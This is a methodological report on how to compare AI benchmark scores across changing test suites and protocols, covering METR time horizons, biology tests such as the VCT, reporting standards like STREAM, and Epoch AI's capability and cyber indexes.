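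Stitching assumes a linking factor of 1 for the three oldest models, but the closest bridge models, the two versions of GPT-4, had factors of 0.65 and 0.42. If the three oldest models' scores had fallen by a similar amount, the long-run doubling time would be roughly 183 days instead of 196. The assumption is more plausible for GPT-2, which can do only tasks that take people a few seconds, because all of the added tasks come from a collection of longer ones. The unchanged figure of 196 days still doesn't confirm that the new suite measures early progress in the same way, because both estimates use the same early data.

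*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, shows how readers can mistake a revision for news about AI. It contrasts METR's old estimate that time horizons double every 7 months with the faster trend since 2024, and presents the change as the most relevant news in the update. A tenfold increase per year means doubling every 110 days. For models released since 2024, the old suite had already given a doubling time of 109 days, and the new suite gives 89 days.

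The old suite gave 1.9 doublings per year for the whole period and 3.4 since 2024, while the new suite gave 4.1 since 2024. About two thirds of the difference between 1.9 and 4.1 comes from the later starting date, and one third from the new suite. The comparison includes no new models.

### Corrections to the calculation

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted success curves. It had been using a regularization penalty that discouraged steep curves. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

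The mistake affected strong and weak models differently. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks. With a slope β of 1, the fitted curve reaches 50% at 9 hours, but with a shallower slope of 0.9, it reaches 50% at 11.5 hours. For a model that succeeds on 10% of one-hour tasks, the shallower slope lowers the horizon from 6.7 minutes to 5.2. Because the penalty raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, it made the trend look too steep.

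The 131-day doubling time predates this correction. If the newest model's horizon in that series fell by the full 20% and the oldest model's stayed the same, the doubling time would be about 137 days. A correction like this is much easier to handle than a change of tasks, because the evaluator can recalculate every horizon from stored results. The danger is mixing figures copied before the correction with figures copied after it, since a 20% error equals 42 days of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

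Old figures can also remain on an evaluator's own pages. The FAQ on METR's page for the newer suite still gave GPT-5's horizon as around 2 hours and 17 minutes. That matches the old suite's estimate of 138 minutes, not the new suite's first estimate of 214. An analyst who compared the FAQ figure with a later model's horizon on the new suite would overstate the growth between the two models by more than half.

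Small changes to the task list can also have large effects when a suite is nearly saturated. METR recalculated the horizons without the 34 public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. The 50% horizon changed by 5 to 10% for most models, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 12 hours to just over 7. If the horizon of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, stayed at about five hours, the doubling time implied by the two models would increase from two months to nearly five.

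Nearly all of this drop came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that supplies five of the suite's tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the result shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. An analyst who scores models only on shared tasks should also check whether the result depends on a few of them.

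Revising task lengths affects the trend less than it affects the horizons themselves. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of estimates made without timings are within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all horizons alike cancels out of the slope.

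That reassurance holds only if the error is the same for short and long tasks. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, their times would understate the length of those tasks in particular, and the doubling time could be wrong too. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### The November 2026 update

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published a further update for METR. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that are more open-ended than those in the original suite or would take people far longer. Some depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

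Longer software tasks extend the existing scale, but tasks that depend on judgment may measure a different ability, which would violate the first requirement for equating. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of coding tasks and 10% of judgment tasks. Its overall score is 80% on a suite of only coding tasks, 66% if a fifth of the tasks depend on judgment, and 45% if half do. No single linking factor can correct for this, because a model with better judgment and weaker coding would need a different factor, so the two kinds of task need separate lines.

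Anyone comparing the update with earlier trends also has to identify the earlier figure correctly. Newsroom America gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, but METR's original long-run estimate was about seven months. The figure closest to four months is the 131 days from Time Horizon 1.1, which covers only models released since 2023. A four-month doubling time in the new suite would look like a large acceleration compared with the seven-month estimate, but like no change compared with the 131-day one. To isolate the effect of the new tasks, an analyst would have to compare the two suites using the same models and starting date.

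### OpenAI's hacking exercises and CVE-Bench

The series of capture-the-flag scores in OpenAI's system cards has a similar break. OpenAI reports pass@12 from 16 attempts at each exercise, but it has used both an "original" and a "refactored" setup, and later cards revise some of the earlier scores. Scores from the two setups are not necessarily comparable, even though both are reported as pass@12.

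A model could link the original and refactored setups if OpenAI had scored the same checkpoint in both, with the same exercises and number of attempts. A revised score in a later card provides this link only if the change in setup is the sole reason for the revision. If OpenAI also corrected the grading or used a better scaffold, the difference between the two scores combines several effects. Without a valid link, the original and refactored scores should be on separate lines.

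Even with a good bridge, adding or subtracting points can mislead near the top of the scale. Suppose a model scores 60% in the original setup and 70% in the refactored one, and a later model scores 98% in the refactored one. Subtracting 10 points would give the later model 88% in the original setup, a failure rate of 12%. Shifting both models by the same amount in log-odds would give it 97%, a failure rate of 3%. To tell which is right, the analyst would need a second bridge model that scores near the top.

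OpenAI runs only 34 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of serious vulnerabilities in web applications. A score of 80% on those 34 could mean anywhere from 68% to 83% on all 40. As with the incomplete versions of Cybench in Anthropic's cards, scores on the same 34 tasks can be compared with each other, but they can be compared with results on the full benchmark only if the other evaluator publishes task-by-task results.

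### When old models are no longer available

It is best to run new tasks on an old model before its developer withdraws it. METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview on the new tasks while both were still available. The new software was not ready, so METR used the old software, Vivaria. The two models' new horizons therefore reflect the new tasks but the old software, a small mismatch that is much better than having no result. If a developer announces a withdrawal while an evaluator is still writing new tasks, the evaluator can run the finished ones before the model becomes unavailable.

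If the model is no longer available, an evaluator with a record of its every attempt at every task can still drop tasks, change their human times and refit the curves. With full transcripts, the evaluator can also regrade the attempts. But the evaluator can't tell from either how the model would have done on a task it never tried.

For such a model, the analyst can only estimate the new score from bridge models. To test how reliable this is, the analyst can hide each bridge model's new score in turn and predict it from the others. With METR's seven models and the two-parameter conversion, the predicted horizon is 164 minutes for GPT-5 (METR measured 214), 6.4 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 (measured 3.6), and about 540 minutes for Opus 4.5 (measured 320). The worst of the seven predictions is wrong by a factor of 1.8, or about 108 days of progress at a doubling time of 131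 days. A converted horizon should have an error bar at least that wide, and the chart should mark it as an estimate.

The predictions are worst for models at either end of the range, where the conversion extrapolates beyond the other bridge models. Withdrawn models are usually at the lower end, so the bridge models should include some of the oldest ones still available. If none of them is close in ability to the withdrawn model, it is safer to end the old line and start a new one, as with a change of token budget.

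Open-weight models are good for linking old and new versions of the suite, because an evaluator can keep a copy and run it on every future version. But they have usually been somewhat behind the best closed models, so they cannot show how a new version affects scores at the frontier. To measure that, the evaluator has to run the newest closed models on both the old and new suites while those models are still available.

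## Scores published without their test conditions

The methods described so far depend on knowing how an evaluator produced each score, but many developers publish little more than the number. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports an accuracy of 65.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about what went wrong in laboratory experiments. The card doesn't give the answer format, the number of questions, the number of runs or an error bar for this score. Such gaps are common in chemistry and biology, where developers also have security reasons for withholding details.

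### What the STREAM standard asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposed a checklist for reporting chemistry and biology benchmarks. The eight-person team includes staff of METR, the research institute GovAI, Stanford and SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the VCT with the Center for AI Safety. The team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

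STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, test construction and grading, elicitation, model performance, human or other baselines, and interpretation. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting its minimum and nothing otherwise. Only information in the report counts, so developers get no credit for details that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. A developer can score highly by describing its tests well, even if the tests were poor or the model is dangerous.

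The criteria cover all seven fields of a protocol:

| Protocol field | What STREAM asks for |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint and safeguards | Version tested, how it differs from the released one, active safeguards, effect of refusals |
| Task list | Number of questions used, number in the full test, and the reason for any subset |
| Scaffold and tools | Prompts, tools and scaffold |
| Inference budget | Limits on tokens or time |
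| Attempts | Number of runs, and any selection of the best answer |
| Grading | Answer format, scoring rules, graders, and departures from the recommended method |
| Averaging | Mean or maximum, with error bars |

A report that earns half a point on a criterion often lacks details needed to build a score series. It can earn half a point on elicitation without giving the token limit, and on uncertainty without giving the number of runs. Another criterion asks for results under alternative test conditions, which could help link scores from two protocols. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, a model scores 47.3% with the standard setup, 52.6% with a better scaffold, and 63.7% with the better scaffold, a larger budget and the best of five answers. The checklist doesn't ask for question-by-question results, which an analyst would need to recompute a score on a different list of questions.

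### How three model reports scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. For most benchmarks, two of the researchers judged each criterion separately, and all three then met to settle disagreements. Only one researcher made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. They sent their findings to the companies for comment.

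OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. Across all the developers' reports, 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one benchmark, and eight of those were fully met.

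No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Of these omissions, the elicitation details matter most for a score series because they include the scaffold and the budget.

The sample is small, and all three auditors had helped write STREAM. They also chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so the average report was probably worse. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, but the Grok 4.5 card, from July 2026, still omits the basics.

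### Missing settings across thousands of results

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar gaps in a much larger collection of about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, mostly unrelated to dangerous capabilities. It checked whether each record included the minimum settings needed to repeat the test. For ordinary benchmarks, these are the limit on output tokens and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. For tests of agents, they also include the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

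At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The token limit was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. For agent tests, the plan and the run limits were always missing. In 180 cases, both a developer and an outside evaluator reported a result. The developers' records for these cases contained none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

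These figures cover only what reached the database, which may not include everything the evaluator published. Some records come from testing software that can log settings automatically, while others come from leaderboards that list only scores. A token limit in a footnote of a system card might never reach the database. The 96.5% is therefore a good estimate of how often someone using such a collection will lack a setting, but it may overestimate how often developers withhold one.

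Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers can rarely compare a score with a second evaluator's result. Among 181 groups of results from several organizations, 94 contained scores that differed by more than 5%, the threshold Reuel and colleagues set. That threshold doesn't account for chance, which can make two single runs of one model on a 100-question test differ by more than 5 points. Many of the disagreements may still come from different protocols, but nobody can tell which ones without the test settings.

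### One virology test, many protocols

The VCT has 322 questions, many of them with images. In the multiple-response format, which SecureBio recommends, the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. In the easier single-select format, it picks the one correct answer from a list. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for Epoch AI (Ho and Berg, 2025), reports a human comparison score of 22.1%. This is the average for expert virologists who took the multiple-response version with internet access and answered questions in their own specialties.

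The question format can determine whether a new model seems better than an older one. OpenAI's report on o3 used single-select questions from an early version of the test, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio tested the same two models with multiple-response questions, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The format also affects comparisons with the human experts, who answered multiple-response questions. o3 was twice as accurate as the experts in that format, but using its single-select score makes it look 2.7 times as accurate.

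The table below adds results from four other sources. SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight coding model, with three other open-weight models. Two scores come second-hand from TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* and LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test*, which are pages on websites that collect results.

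| Model | Score | Source | Known | Unknown or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and o3 | 59% each | OpenAI, in Reed and colleagues | Single-select, early question set | Full elicitation, error bars |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | In a chart | Google DeepMind, in Reed and colleagues | Single-select, early question set, error bars | Exact score, full elicitation |
| o1 | 35% | SecureBio, in Reed and colleagues | Multiple-response | Runs, token limit |
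| o3 | 44% | SecureBio, in Reed and colleagues | Multiple-response | Runs, token limit |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | TakeoverBench | Model name | Format, questions, runs |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 61.0% | LLM Stats | Model configuration | Exact format, questions, runs |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 52.0% ± 0.3 | SecureBio | 322 questions, at least 10 runs, "xhigh" reasoning, content filters off, no refusals | Token limit; format is almost certainly multiple-response |
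| gpt-oss-120b | 40.7% ± 8.3 | Meta | Multiple-response, 101 text-only questions, token limit, temperature | Score on questions with images |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.3% ± 7.4 | Meta | As above | As above |
| Qwen3-Coder | 25.7% ± 8.0 | Meta | As above | As above |
| CWM | 23.8% ± 6.2 | Meta | As above | As above |
| Grok 4.5 | 65.5% | xAI | Released checkpoint, "high" reasoning | Format, questions, runs, error bars |

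Even the error bars measure different things. Meta's cover both the variation between runs and the uncertainty from using a limited number of questions. SecureBio's margin of 0.3 points for GPT-5.5 is too small to include the uncertainty from question count, which would add several points even with 322 questions. A reader who compared the margins directly would think the GPT-5.5 score was more than twenty times as precise as Meta's.

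### Which VCT scores can share a line

SecureBio's multiple-response scores of 35% for o1, 44% for o3 and 52% for GPT-5.5 show the trend across models best, because one organization produced all three, probably with the same questions. Before relying on that trend, an analyst should confirm the number of runs, the reasoning settings and the treatment of refusals for o1 and o3.

The single-select scores for o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could share a second line, with a warning that two companies ran the tests. Continuing this line with GPT-5.5 would be a mistake, because the score would appear to fall from 59% to 52%. OpenAI itself has changed formats. Its card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a later biology model, lists a "multi-select" virology test.

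An analyst can compare Meta's four scores with one another, but not with results on all 322 questions. SecureBio also charts scores for the text-only questions, which an analyst could compare with Meta's after checking that the question lists and other settings match. Meta's scores are best-effort ones because it tried several system prompts and reported the best result.

The scores for Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.5 shouldn't be plotted on any line yet. TakeoverBench chose the VCT partly because Anthropic had described it as shared across major developers, but developers can run the same test differently.

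The two Grok scores can't safely be compared with each other either. They suggest a gain of 4.5 points in eight months if the format stayed the same. Moving from single-select to the harder multiple-response format lowered o1's score by 24 points and o3's by 15. If xAI made the same switch between the two Grok models, the gain on a constant format could be 20 to 29 points. If it switched to the easier format, the score could have fallen by 11 to 20 points.

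Model and test names alone may not show which configuration was tested or which test was used. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) covers one configuration that reasons before it answers and one that responds directly. xAI's later Grok 4.6 card lists both a "Virology Capabilities Test" and a "Biosecurity VCT", which an analyst could easily mistake for the same test.

### How selective reporting changes a trend

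Developers choose which tests to publish, and they may stop reporting a test once models reach the maximum score. Suppose a developer publishes the average of two tests. One model scores 90% and 40%, averaging 65%, and its successor scores 95% and 55%, averaging 75%. If the developer replaces the first test with a harder one, on which the successor scores 25%, the published average falls to 40%, even though the successor improved on both original tests. Dropping a saturated test does less harm if each test is plotted separately, because the missing points would have been nearly flat.

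The harm is greater when a developer drops a test too early. Anthropic's Claude 4 system card called the VCT saturated because the model had outscored the human experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because the highest score at the time was 43.8%. If everyone had stopped using the test then, no series of scores would show the later rise to 52%.

Adding a test because the newest model does well on it exaggerates progress. Suppose a model truly gains 10 points on each of five tests, and each measured gain has an independent standard error of 5 points. A developer that publishes only the largest measured gain will report 15.8 points on average. For dangerous capabilities, developers may instead have an incentive to report low scores, because a high score can bring extra safety requirements, as Ho and Berg point out. A developer that publishes only the smallest measured gain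 will report 4.2 points on average.

Scores on other tests are published only for the newest models, which leaves too few points to estimate a trend. Suppose scores rise steadily by 20 points a year, and each score has a standard error of 3 points. With five models released half a year apart, the standard error of the estimated slope is 1.9 points a year. With only the last two models, it is 8.5 points a year, and two points can't show whether progress is speeding up. xAI's Grok 4.5 card compares the model with its rivals on most coding tests, but its biology section gives scores only for Grok 4.5.

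Sometimes a developer publishes no test results until well after release. Fortune (2025) reported in July that xAI had released Grok 4 and earlier models without publishing any safety tests. A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) described the model's dual-use capabilities, which have both beneficial and harmful uses, as a large step up from the previous generation. Without published results for the earlier models, outsiders could not measure the increase.

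Ho and Berg also found uneven coverage among the eight developers they reviewed in June 2025. Anthropic had reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI four for o3 and o4-mini. They found no published results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. A chart of the highest published score in each period may therefore miss the best model available, because it includes only the models whose results developers chose to report.

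To limit these biases, an analyst should settle both the list of tests and the rule for leaving out scores before looking at the trend. Listing every major model, including those without a score, keeps gaps visible on the chart. Fitting the trend only to tests that cover the whole period also helps.

### A record for every point

Each point needs a provenance record, which states where the score came from and which parts of its protocol are known. For Grok 4.5 it might look like this:

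| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 65.5%, printed in a table |
| Document | xAI's card dated July 14, 2026, section 7.1 |
| Other editions | One with biology in section 8; compare the score |
| Model | Released checkpoint, "high" reasoning |
| Answer format | Unknown |
| Questions | Number unknown; described as multimodal |
| Runs and error bars | Unknown |
| Safeguards during the test | Unconfirmed |
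| Rough multiple-response score | 41.5% to 65.5% |
| Question for xAI | Which format, how many questions and how many runs? |

The comparable score is a range because the answer format is unknown. If xAI used multiple-response questions, the comparable score is 65.5%. If it used single-select questions, subtracting o3's difference of 15 points gives 50.5%, and subtracting o1's 24 gives 41.5%. Grok 4.5 could therefore be 13.5 points ahead of GPT-5.5 or 10.5 points behind. The true uncertainty is wider, because the conversion is based on only two models. Those models had identical single-select scores but differed by nine points on multiple-response questions, so a single-select score can't be converted precisely.

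Analysts should mark every field as stated, inferred or unknown. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort and safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest setting it deploys. An analyst could infer from this the setting behind a capability score in that update, but should not assume it applies to older cards. Some details are in a separate document. Google DeepMind, for example, publishes full results in safety reports and only summarizes them in model cards.

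A score read from a chart also needs to be labeled as such and given an error margin. If the axis from 0 to 100% is 400 pixels tall, a two-pixel reading error shifts the score by half a percentage point. That is negligible next to Meta's error bars of 6 to 8 points, but larger than SecureBio's of 0.3 points.

Analysts should keep old values when a developer publishes new ones. The card for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, gives better results for o3 on tests of false statements than o3's own card does, because the later tests let o3 browse too. Both sets of results are valid, but they come from different test protocols. The second edition of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has different section numbers from the first, so a record that cites only "Grok 4.5 card, section 7", without the edition, could lead a reader to the wrong tests.

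Dates also need checking. OpenAI dated the original o3 card April 16, 2025, but the copy on its safety site is dated March 1, 2024. A program that collected dates from the site would place o3 more than a year too early. On SecureBio's line, this would roughly halve the apparent rate of progress from o3 to GPT-5.5.

A zero can also be a missing value. In its card, xAI lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.0% on the hacking benchmark CyberGym and explains in a footnote that Anthropic's models refused every task. For another test in the same card, xAI leaves refused tasks out of the average. An analyst who wants to measure ability should enter the CyberGym result as missing and record the refusals separately. SecureBio plots models that refuse more than a quarter of a test as transparent points, which keeps them on the chart without suggesting that their scores are as reliable as the others.

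The easiest way to find a missing test condition is to ask the evaluator. If xAI confirmed that it used multiple-response questions, the 24-point range for Grok 4.5 would disappear. The analyst should record who replied and when, and ask the evaluator to publish the answer so that others can check it.

### Reasons for withholding details

The strongest reason for withholding test conditions is security. A question about modifying a pathogen might reveal dangerous information, and a full account of elicitation might help people get around a model's safeguards. Publishing test questions can also spoil a benchmark, because later models may be trained on the answers. Reed and colleagues reply that a single example question adds little risk of spoiling the benchmark, and that the developer can black out its sensitive parts.

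These concerns don't justify most of the gaps in the VCT table. An attacker learns nothing useful from the answer format, the number of questions, the number of runs or the method of averaging. The effort of reporting these details is also a weak reason to omit them, since the evaluator already knows them and can state them in a sentence or two. McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid adding much work for safety teams, who often write reports under severe time pressure. Reporting results under alternative test conditions takes more work, because the evaluator has to run the test again.

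Prompts, scaffolds and extra training are harder to disclose, since they may be commercially valuable as well as sensitive. STREAM lets a developer share sensitive details with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body instead. A statement that the elicitation was thorough would help readers judge one score, but it wouldn't tell them whether that score is comparable with last year's. For that, the independent body would need to compare both protocols and state publicly whether they match and, if not, which fields changed, which it could do without revealing any prompts.

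## Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Scores from different benchmarks can't be compared directly, even if they are fully documented. Developers choose different tests, and most tests separate the best models for only a year or two before scores approach the maximum. Item response theory can link two versions of one suite, and can also link benchmarks that have no tasks in common, as long as some models have been tested on more than one of them.

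### The equation

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a model of this kind to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the possible combinations, so most models had no score on most benchmarks. The method became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new results appear. Its central equation is

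score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, as in METR's time horizon formula. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. METR measures difficulty separately by timing people, but here the difficulty estimate comes from fitting the models' scores.

The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model's ability must rise by about 35 index points for its score to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but by only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability near its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of abilities.

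Ho and colleagues chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. As when linking suites, adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling them all and halving the slopes doesn't either, so the analyst has to fix two values by convention. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 140 means only that a model is halfway between those two.

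Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's score can change when results for other models are added. This happens because the index is fitted to all the data at once. The index values in a chart should therefore all come from the same edition.

### Three models and two benchmarks

Suppose three models have taken an easy benchmark, a hard one, or both:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
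| A | 50% | not tested |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | not tested | 50% |

Assume for now that both slopes are 1, and set the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0. Model A scored 50% on it, so A's ability is also 0. B's 88% on the same benchmark corresponds to log-odds of 2, which puts B's ability at 2. B's 12% on the hard benchmark corresponds to log-odds of −2, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 2 units above B's ability, at 4. C scored 50% on it, so C's ability is 4. The equation predicts that C would score 98% on the easy benchmark and that A would score 2% on the hard one, even though A and C have never taken the same test.

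A and C can be compared only through B. Suppose B used a better scaffold on the hard benchmark than C did, and would have scored 5% with C's scaffold. Then the hard benchmark's difficulty should be 4.9, and C's estimated ability should be almost a full unit higher. If ten models linked the two benchmarks instead of one, an error like this in one of them would matter much less.

Thin overlap also leaves the slopes undetermined. The hard benchmark's difficulty and C's ability are both 3 if the benchmark's slope is 2, but both 6 if its slope is 0.5. C's lead over A could therefore be 3 units or 6, and either value reproduces all four scores exactly.

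Testing A on the hard benchmark would barely help to estimate the slope. A would score 5% if the slope is 0.5, 2% if it is 1 and 0.2% if it is 2. On a benchmark of 40 tasks, that is about two tasks, one task or none. A fourth model that scored 95% on the easy benchmark would be far more informative, because it would score 18%, 27% or 50% on the hard one for the same three slopes. The most useful bridge models score well away from 0 and 100% on at least one of the benchmarks whose slope is in doubt.

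Epoch AI's general index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues had required scores on four benchmarks, whatever those scores were. When they relaxed that requirement, most ability estimates stayed similar, but more were implausibly high or low. They also suspected that their fit overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which nearly every model still scored close to zero.

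### How much one number leaves out

The equation assumes that a single ability explains a model's scores on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues found this a reasonable approximation. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit explained an average of 81% of the variation between models. They also refitted the equation 100 times, leaving out a random set of benchmarks each time. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set.

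Some errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. If an index adds several coding benchmarks and no visual ones, Claude models' scores will rise even if the models haven't changed.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested the assumption on more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. They compared six possible structures, including one with only a general ability and another that added a separate skill for each benchmark. They measured how often each structure ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one in data withheld from the fit, where guessing would give 50%. The general ability alone scored 90%, and adding the separate skills raised this to 95%. A single number therefore captures most of what those benchmarks have in common, but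 the remainder isn't just noise. The leaderboard covers open models and ordinary benchmarks, so these figures could differ for hacking tests.

### What went into Epoch AI's cyber index

In June 2026, Epoch AI built an index of models' hacking ability to find out whether Claude Mythos Preview was as large an advance as Anthropic had claimed. Most of the index's roughly fifteen benchmarks measure how well models can exploit software weaknesses. Only one, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is specifically about defence, and it tests how well they write rules for detecting attacks.

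In the current version, described in *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI first fits the general and hacking benchmarks together to estimate their difficulties and slopes. It then holds those values fixed and re-estimates each model's ability from its hacking scores alone. This puts the result on the same scale as the general index and makes both indexes rise at the same overall pace. Readers can therefore use the cyber index to spot a sudden jump in hacking ability, but not to tell whether hacking ability has grown faster than general ability over several years.

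Before fitting anything, Epoch AI had to decide what to do with scores from many protocols:

| Type of decision | What went into the June index |
|---|---|
| Keeping protocols apart | Separate benchmarks for results at pass@1, pass@8 (smart contracts), pass@12 (OpenAI's CTFs) and pass@16 (OpenAI's ranges); separate benchmarks for OpenAI's original and refactored CTF setups; separate entries for the early and April checkpoints of Mythos Preview |
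| Leaving scores out | No AISI range runs below 100 million tokens, except GPT-4o's; no "Cooling Tower" result for the April checkpoint; no OpenAI CTF or CVE-Bench results without browsing |
| Choosing between scores | The newest system card where OpenAI's cards disagree; the better of the two ExploitBench variants for each model and vulnerability |
| Rescaling | CyberGym capped at 95% and ExploitGym at 65%; steps completed on AISI's ranges converted to percentages; odds of success on a private test by the security company XBOW converted to success rates |
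| Reading values off charts | AISI's CTFs and its later results on "The Last Ones"; most smart-contract results; XBOW's test; one CTI-REALM score |
| Inferring a value from text | 100% for Mythos Preview on smart contracts, from a remark that it had exploited every vulnerability tested |

The exception for GPT-4o is easy to defend. Its progress on the ranges had levelled off well before its limit of 10 million tokens, so another 90 million would probably have changed little. Omitting "Cooling Tower" loses information, because only the April checkpoint had completed that range. The index uses the average number of steps, which AISI had not published.

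One reason to prefer the newest system card is that it often gives corrected scores for older models, under the same protocol as the newest model. But a model that later cards omit keeps its old score, so the series can still mix protocols.

The caps account for tasks that no model could be expected to solve. Epoch AI judged that about 5% of CyberGym's vulnerability descriptions were too vague. ExploitGym estimates that attackers could run their own code through only 60 to 70% of its 898 vulnerabilities, so Epoch AI treated 65% of them, or about 584, as achievable. Mythos Preview's 157 successes then count as 27% instead of 17%.

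### A separate benchmark for each protocol

Epoch AI treated pass@12 scores as a separate benchmark, which avoided a very imprecise conversion to pass@1 scores. Exercises are easier with twelve attempts, and the fit accounts for this by giving the pass@12 benchmark a lower difficulty. The same approach works for a change of scaffold, token budget or answer format, as long as all scores within the new benchmark were obtained with the same protocol.

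The main drawback of treating the two setups as separate benchmarks is that fewer models share a benchmark. The analyst must estimate a difficulty and slope for each additional benchmark from the same number of scores. OpenAI used its original CTF setup for o3 and earlier models and the refactored one for GPT-5 and later. No model has scores on both, so the link between them depends on how these models did on other benchmarks. The analyst avoids assuming a conversion between the setups but has to assume that one ability explains scores on all of the other benchmarks too.

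Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves also doubles its weight, as Ho and colleagues point out, because the fit counts every score equally. AISI's CTFs enter the cyber index as four benchmarks, one for each difficulty level, while all 898 of ExploitGym's vulnerabilities enter as one. An analyst could correct for this by giving each of AISI's four scores a quarter of the normal weight.

Another problem is that pass@k scores don't follow the curve in the equation. Suppose all the tasks in a benchmark are equally hard and a model's pass@1 follows the curve exactly. Raising its pass@12 from 10% to 50% takes 1.9 units of ability, but raising it from 50% to 90% takes only 1.3. The equation treats the two gains as equal, so it overstates the second relative to the first. The size of this error in a real suite depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty.

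Finally, an analyst can separate only the protocols they know to be different. ExploitGym pairs each model with its developer's recommended scaffold, yet it enters the index as one benchmark. If Claude Code suits these tasks better than Codex does, the index will include that advantage in its estimate of the Claude models' capability.

### Mythos Preview's lead over the trend

Epoch AI estimated that the April checkpoint of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Dividing a model's distance above the trend line by the line's slope gives its lead in time. If the trend rose by 15 points a year, for example, a model 8.75 points above it would be 7 months ahead.

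The two intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months, but this doesn't show that the models might be equally capable, because both estimates use the same trend line. An error in that line would move both estimates in the same direction. An interval for the difference between the models would be more informative.

The index also helps explain why observers had disagreed about Mythos Preview. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as capable. Others had relied on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum. The newer ExploitBench and ExploitGym were still hard enough to show a difference between them.

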